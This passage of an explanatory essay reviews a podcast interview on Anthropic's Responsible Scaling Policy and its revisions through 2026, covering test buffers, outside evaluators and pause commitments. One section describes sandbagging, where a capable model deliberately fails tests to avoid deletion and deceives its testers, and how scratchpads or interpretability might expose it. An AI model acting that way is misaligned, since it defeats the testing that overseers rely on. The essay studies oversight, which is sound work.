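Effective compute can therefore grow by only about another half before the model reaches the red line. Training may use up some of that margin while the tests are running, since the policy allows it to continue. Usually the margin would be larger. If the model crosses the yellow line one doubling after one test and one doubling before the next, effective compute can still triple between the second test and the red line. Testing at every doubling, which the policy suggested might be necessary at higher levels, would guarantee about that much margin.

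The sixfold figure was a target, and Joseph said Anthropic didn't really know how much effective compute separated the yellow lines from the red ones.

Wiblin raised an objection with Joseph from Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who had been a guest on the podcast. Mowshowitz argued that a sixfold buffer was too small for tests at fourfold intervals, because an ability might appear suddenly or the testers might miss part of what a model could do. Anthropic would then have a dangerous and expensive model that it would be reluctant to delete. As Wiblin presented it, a larger buffer would solve the problem.

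Mowshowitz went further in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, where he distrusted the assumption that abilities grow smoothly with compute. He argued that if a model got through the buffer, choosing new numbers would not help, because Anthropic would have discovered that it didn't understand how its models improve. He thought Anthropic should then treat every model as one level more dangerous than the tests indicated, and ideally stop scaling until it knew exactly what had gone wrong.

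Joseph answered that the size of the buffer was a judgement call. He said the jumps between Anthropic's models were confidential, but that the one from Claude 2 to Claude 3 was "bigger than that gap". So the policy allowed less than one generation's improvement, which felt reasonable to him. This is somewhat reassuring to anyone who used both models and found neither frightening. But if he meant the whole sixfold buffer, a model could go from below the yellow line to beyond the red line in a single generation. Anthropic would then have to rely on tests during training, when a model may lack abilities that later stages bring out, as the policy acknowledges.

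Joseph also had no answer to the worry about sudden jumps. He said the clearest sign that the buffer was too small would be a model that went far past the yellow line when the previous model hadn't reached it. He conceded that by then the failure would already have happened.

### Joseph's case for the policy

Joseph liked that people could agree on the policy without agreeing about the danger. Someone who expects a catastrophe and someone who finds the idea absurd can both accept that if a model can do X, its developer should do Y. The sceptic just expects never to have to do Y. (*The current state of RSPs* makes much the same argument.) Wiblin asked whether any sceptics had changed their minds. Joseph said some still saw no point in thinking about it, but that OpenAI and Google had published similar policies. This shows that the idea appealed to AI companies, but not necessarily to sceptics.

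The agreement also leaves open what to do when nobody knows whether the model can do X. Under Anthropic's policy, training continues unless a test raises an alarm, so it also continues when a test misses something. Mowshowitz quoted Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, who wanted the opposite default, in which developers don't scale up unless they really need to.

Joseph's second argument was that safety teams face the same pressure to deliver as product teams once a missing safeguard can block a release. The company then judges them by whether they succeeded rather than by how much they spent. He said somebody from a safety team asked him about once a week when ASL-3 would arrive, because their deadline depended on when a model reached a certain capability. About 8% of Anthropic's staff worked on security. I find the argument about incentives his most convincing, although people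 under pressure to deliver can also be tempted to accept weaker evidence that a safeguard works.

Joseph had some sympathy for people who wanted AI companies to pause immediately. But because AI products were already clearly useful and the catastrophic risks weren't yet obvious, he thought only the most careful companies would stop while the rest carried on. He preferred to wait until a company could show that its model had dangerous abilities and that it had tried and failed to make the model safe. The company could then recommend that everyone else pause too, and he thought far more people would be persuaded.

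A company that pauses because of its own test results may end up pausing alone. Joseph's argument works only if those results would persuade competitors and governments, some of which would have strong reasons not to be persuaded. Mowshowitz agreed that partial pauses can stop the wrong people or end in a sudden rush forward. He still expected even fairly flawed ones to do more good than harm, partly because they might grow into a full pause.

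Wiblin's more modest suggestion was that Anthropic practise using the next level's safeguards before it needed them. Joseph said that treating harmless models with that much caution would deny people a lot of benefits and lead many to conclude Anthropic was crazy.

### When a model fails a test

Joseph's biggest reservation about the policy was under-elicitation, where testers don't try hard enough to draw out everything a model can do and may conclude that it lacks an ability it has. "No negative result is final," he said, because a better researcher might succeed tomorrow, so he wanted Anthropic's best researchers working on the tests. The 2023 policy acknowledges that nobody can establish a true upper limit on a model's abilities. It calls for testers to train the model for the kind of task in question and give it tools, and for someone to read the record of each failure to see whether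 the model merely got stuck.

The buffer leaves little room for this kind of error. Suppose the testers draw out only what a model with two-thirds of the effective compute could do. They won't notice that a model has crossed the yellow line at 100 units until it reaches 150. In the worst case, they test just before that point and the next test comes at about 600 units, which is the red line, leaving no margin.

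Wiblin then raised sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A very capable model might do this if it expected its developer to delete it for being dangerous. He wondered whether testers could reward any hint of willingness until the model revealed what it could do. Joseph said further training can certainly remove a model's refusals, but he wasn't sure it would work on a model that was trying to trick its testers.

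Joseph's main hope was that weaker models would try to deceive their testers and get caught, so that developers would know to stop before they built a model that could succeed. He didn't think this was certain, since a sudden jump in ability could skip that stage. It also depends on testers noticing the early attempts, which they could miss because a model that recognises a test and deliberately fails it can look the same as one that can't pass.

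Joseph mentioned two ways to tell them apart. Researchers can read a scratchpad where the model writes its thoughts, which is hidden from the system that scores the model. Or they can examine the model's internal workings for signs that it intends to fail. By 2024 researchers had tried scratchpads only on models too weak to be catastrophically dangerous, and Joseph thought they would need much more robust tools later. The 2023 policy had also anticipated that an ASL-4 model might know enough about its situation to hide abilities in some tests.

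### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic first used the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2. It had earlier decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the ASL-3 safeguards.

*Activating ASL-3 Protections* says that Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards. By then the policy required them for any model that Anthropic had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold, and it also allowed the company to be more cautious than necessary. Anthropic did determine that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 safeguards.

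Besides the security controls, Anthropic added narrow protections against people using Claude for extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Separate AI models called classifiers check what users ask and what Claude answers, and block dangerous exchanges. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, tricks that get past the safeguards reliably enough to extract a long series of instructions. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, and it warned that the classifiers would sometimes block innocent questions.

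The safeguards were ready in time, so Anthropic didn't have to delay the model while it built them, as you'd expect from Joseph's argument about incentives. But Anthropic had acted without knowing whether the model could do X, and it cited as one benefit being able to refine the protections "before we needed them". Wiblin had suggested something similar a year earlier.

Acting on doubt makes sense when the safeguards exist and the company can afford them, but it is much harder at a level whose safeguards nobody has built, where doubt alone would be a reason to pause. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had moved its notes on the ASLs to an appendix.

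OpenAI had similar trouble in 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. Only a failed test can show that a model lacks an ability, and OpenAI's newest models no longer failed even the AI Security Institute's hardest range.

Running capability tests can also be dangerous. Mowshowitz had warned that developers should at some point start to worry about running them, possibly as early as ASL-3. The Hugging Face break-in happened during such a test.

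## Wiblin's doubts that Anthropic would keep the policy, and what it has done since

Everything Joseph described depends on Anthropic following its own rules when they become expensive. Wiblin spent much of the interview on whether it would, raising his own objections and others he had collected on Twitter. He used Claude several times a day and had seen Anthropic top safety rankings of AI companies, but he didn't want to rely on anybody's good character.

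### A company that judges itself

The 2023 policy called for security that made theft "unlikely" for criminals and possible for states only at "significant expense". Wiblin asked who decides what those words mean. He accepted that a figure might give false precision, but thought vague words left Anthropic too much discretion when a lot of money was at stake. Anthropic also decides how hard to look for the model abilities that would delay its products.

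Joseph called the criticism valid. An internal team checked that the tests were done properly, and whistleblowers could speak up, but the policy still relied on good faith. He hoped to make the wording more concrete over time, but a precise rule can turn out to be wrong, and changing it means losing some credibility.

Wiblin compared this to company accounts, which the law requires outside auditors to check. Joseph said he would also feel more comfortable with outsiders doing the checking. But accountancy is an established profession with clear rules, and in 2024 nobody had comparable standing to certify that a model couldn't copy itself across the internet.

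Anthropic's first review of its own conduct, in October 2024, supports both men. Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. The delay hardly matters, but the omissions are an example of what Joseph feared most, which was testers not trying hard enough. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, since outsiders could not have discovered them.

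The wording has mostly become less concrete since then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) asks for "a strong argument" that a model is safe, whereas earlier versions listed required controls. Anthropic said fixed lists had proved too rigid. It also acknowledged that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument, so who judges it now matters more.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models. It must get an outside review if the report covers a model past the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close relationships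 with its staff. They see a nearly complete report and publish their comments.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has had deeper access to the company than that. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR helped develop the idea of such policies, so it isn't a complete outsider.

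METR published two assessments on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. According to AP (2026), the other found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

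That second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and reveal whether they depended on redacted material. Financial auditors don't publish a client's ledgers either, but investors trust them partly because the law sets their duties, whereas METR had access because Anthropic invited it.

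### Whether Anthropic could just drop the policy

The most common reply to Wiblin on Twitter was that the policy has no legal force, so Anthropic could abandon it when it mattered. One person added that Anthropic had not kept earlier, less formal commitments to avoid advancing AI capabilities.

Joseph answered that Anthropic's board had formally adopted the policy, and that anyone who wanted to ignore it would have to win over the board, the leadership and the staff. If he told his team to train a model the policy forbade, he said, they would reply, "No, Nick, we're not going to do that." He also pointed to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of the board and was eventually due to elect most of it.

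Wiblin pointed to OpenAI, where people had expected the nonprofit board to keep the company focused on safety. The board fired chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back within days. Wiblin concluded that the people formally in charge don't always hold the power. The example is also awkward for Joseph because employees protect a policy only as long as they want to keep it, and OpenAI's staff helped overrule its board.

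Joseph suggested judging companies by their record. He said people should trust Anthropic less if it changed the policy in a way that "everyone thought was silly and really added risks". Anthropic published nine versions of the policy in under three years, so people have many changes to judge.

| Version | Took effect | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with the promise to pause if safeguards were not ready |
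| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests and the sixfold buffer with more general requirements |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define each level's tests before building models at the level below |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Made clear that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit |
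| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research, and let fewer staff see complete Risk Reports |

Some of these changes are the kind Joseph had defended in advance. Under version 2.0, for example, the early signs of autonomy he had described no longer automatically triggered ASL-3, because Anthropic had decided that those abilities weren't dangerous enough to justify it. Joseph had already called them "pretty simple" and said Anthropic should be free to replace a test that turned out to be too easy.

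Version 2.1 is harder to defend because it removed a deadline that could have stopped training, shortly before that deadline would have mattered. Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, and Wiblin understood this to mean that it would pause if the definition wasn't finished. Anthropic dropped the promise at the end of March 2025 and first used its ASL-3 safeguards within two months. It explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, and committed instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added new thresholds in the same version.

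### The insiders that ASL-3 no longer covers

Anthropic called version 2.2 a minor revision because it changed only a footnote. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new footnote excluded all insiders compromised by a state, and all sophisticated insiders, even those with no link to a state.

Anthropic argued that the danger ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, for instance to get help with a biological weapon. It thought these people were more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. This is reasonable if each thief keeps the model private, but one employee who posts the weights online gives everybody an unguarded copy, much as happened when an employee of a Mistral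 client posted Miqu. Nevo's calculation about 50 trusted people also shows that a small group can carry a large risk.

By Joseph's standard, the revision probably added some risk on paper. It's less clear whether the revision made the weights easier to steal, because Anthropic kept controls that also hinder insiders, including the rule that two people must approve access. The revision instead changed how much Anthropic claimed those controls could do. Anthropic activated ASL-3 the same month.

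### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional commitment. Version 3.4 separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that its model is safe. In the second situation, Anthropic must at least match those competitors' protections.

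A single reckless company near the front is enough to release Anthropic from both promises. Suppose three companies are about to reach the threshold and one of them is careless. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and not every competitor is safe. In cases that neither promise covers, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. If it goes ahead mainly because others are creating the danger anyway, it must explain its reasoning publicly, and both the board and the Trust must approve.

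Anthropic begins its defence by arguing that if responsible developers stop and others don't, the least careful companies will set the pace of development, and those that stopped will lose their ability to do safety research. It admitted that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also reported that its tests had not produced the clear results it had expected in 2023. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. Even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high, and stronger models are released before such a trial ends. Without clear evidence, Anthropic had a weak case for asking governments and competitors to act. It could have technically kept its old promise by defining ASL-4 in a way that made compliance easy, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

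The argument against the change is that Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise. Joseph told Wiblin in 2024 that only the most careful companies would join an immediate pause, yet he still said Anthropic should stop if it couldn't make a dangerous model safe. An unconditional promise is most valuable when competitors are behaving badly, because a company is most tempted to go ahead then. Under the new terms, outsiders can rely on Anthropic to delay mainly when delaying would harm it least.

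Joseph's test doesn't settle the matter. Not everybody would call the change silly, and it added risk only if Anthropic would otherwise have paused and the pause would have helped. But the test is lenient, since a company can weaken a promise for sincere and well-argued reasons. The protections Joseph listed also work better against breaking the policy than against rewriting it. His team could refuse to train a model the policy forbade, but it couldn't cite the policy once the board had approved a new version that allowed the model. Under version 3.4, the board must consult the Trust about changes but doesn't need its consent.

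In exchange, Anthropic introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on but isn't bound to meet. One goal was to find ways past its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reported meeting that goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Joseph's argument that deadlines get safety work done seems to hold even when missing a goal wouldn't stop a release.

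### Promising security that nobody can provide

Wiblin's third objection was that Anthropic could not meet the requirements of the policy's higher levels, which committed it to protecting its weights from the most capable states. Nobody knew how to do that. He expected Anthropic to have to choose between pausing for months or years and weakening the policy, and he thought it might well give in to pressure to weaken it.

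Joseph said Anthropic should pause, put all its effort into safety and security, and bring in outside experts. If that failed, it should explain the danger publicly and urge governments and other companies to act. He didn't think the policy would ever demand zero risk, and he saw the commercial damage from a pause as one more way for a company to fail. He added that people don't have to follow incentives, and gave the example of Wiblin, who could surely earn more outside podcasting.

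The 2023 policy also had an exception that, as Wiblin read it, let Anthropic go ahead with something it considered dangerous if a less careful competitor was pulling far enough ahead. He worried that this could easily happen and would defeat the policy's purpose. Joseph described the clause as "a bit more of a last resort than a loophole", intended for an extreme race in the final stages of building AGI. In 2026 Anthropic turned that last resort into an ordinary part of the policy, so whether it has promised to wait depends on what competitors do.

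Anthropic therefore chose the weaker policy before it reached the higher levels. One reason it gave was RAND's finding that SL5 was not yet possible. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4 for models past the research threshold, with controls that apply even to a company's chief executive. For its own models past that threshold, Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security research and keep comprehensive records of its AI development.

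Anthropic soon had to apply that threshold. It counts the threshold as met if models could replace its whole research and engineering staff at a competitive cost. It also counts it as met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double speed, a year's improvement would be 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

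On 10 November 2026, Anthropic amended its prospectus, the document it files with regulators before selling shares, to say that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quoted the company as basing this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what current models had done. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Version 2.2 had also required safeguards if AI research accelerated dramatically. Anthropic has since redefined the threshold, so it's hard to know whether the old policy would have forced a pause.

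On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* a delay in training as well. Both stories came from an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

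Amodei had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies should slow down. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He feared that authoritarian states would develop it first, and he thought AI could be built safely.

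A pause in general release keeps new models away from customers who might misuse them. It does less to stop models from speeding up research inside Anthropic, which is what the threshold measures, or to stop someone from stealing an unreleased model's weights. The delay in training is more relevant to both risks. Amodei described Anthropic's actions as voluntary, so they are stronger evidence that its leaders will sometimes give up revenue for safety, as Joseph expected, than that the policy can make them do it.

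In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Joseph had also expected governments to respond once the danger was obvious. Wiblin thought Joseph might be right, and cited the commentator Stefan Schubert, who uses the term "sleepwalk bias" for the assumption that people in the future will ignore an obvious problem. In February 2026 Anthropic found that the federal government was moving slowly and cared more about competitiveness. By November, according to Amodei, a White House accord was recommending that the whole industry adopt measures similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

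### Putting a number on acceptable risk

Wiblin had read that in established fields such as aviation, experts estimate the chance of a failure and compare it with a stated limit. He wanted Anthropic to do the same. If it privately put the chance of losing its weights at 1% to 3% a year but told the public that theft was "extremely unlikely", a government might wrongly conclude that there was nothing to worry about. At 3% a year, the chance of at least one theft in five years is about 14%.

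Joseph found such numbers very useful among colleagues, but he worried that the public would assume they had been calculated. Anthropic had not seen enough governments try to steal its weights to work out how often they would succeed. Wiblin conceded that a company acting in bad faith could claim to be under the limit. Version 3.4 of the policy sets no numerical limit, though Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk.

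### From company policy to law

Wiblin came away thinking that policies like Anthropic's were "a solid step forward" and a good way to learn what works. But he thought they would have to become law, with outside groups or auditors running them, to achieve their full potential. Joseph agreed that they were no substitute for regulation, since a company's policy doesn't constrain companies that don't have one.

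80,000 Hours had some connection to the company Wiblin was judging. Joseph said in the interview that 80,000 Hours staff were among those who first urged him to work on AI, and that the organisation later contacted him and persuaded him to move into safety work sooner. Wiblin hadn't realised it had influenced him so much. The episode also included a long pitch for jobs at Anthropic.

Mowshowitz strongly opposed people taking jobs that make leading models more capable, because he thought such work left less time to solve the safety problems. Wiblin put this objection to Joseph, who had such a job. Joseph replied that he doubted the other companies would slow down if Anthropic disappeared. Wiblin still asked hard questions, but 80,000 Hours has some stake in the answers because it helps people into AI careers.

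The law has moved part of the way towards what Wiblin wanted. Anthropic says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act have started to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. It also says that policies like its own helped shape these requirements. It addresses them partly in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and still calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

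Anthropic now also favours having outsiders decide whether a model is safe, which goes much further than a duty to publish a framework. It wrote in version 3.4 of its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and judge their safety arguments. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies may let AI improve itself.
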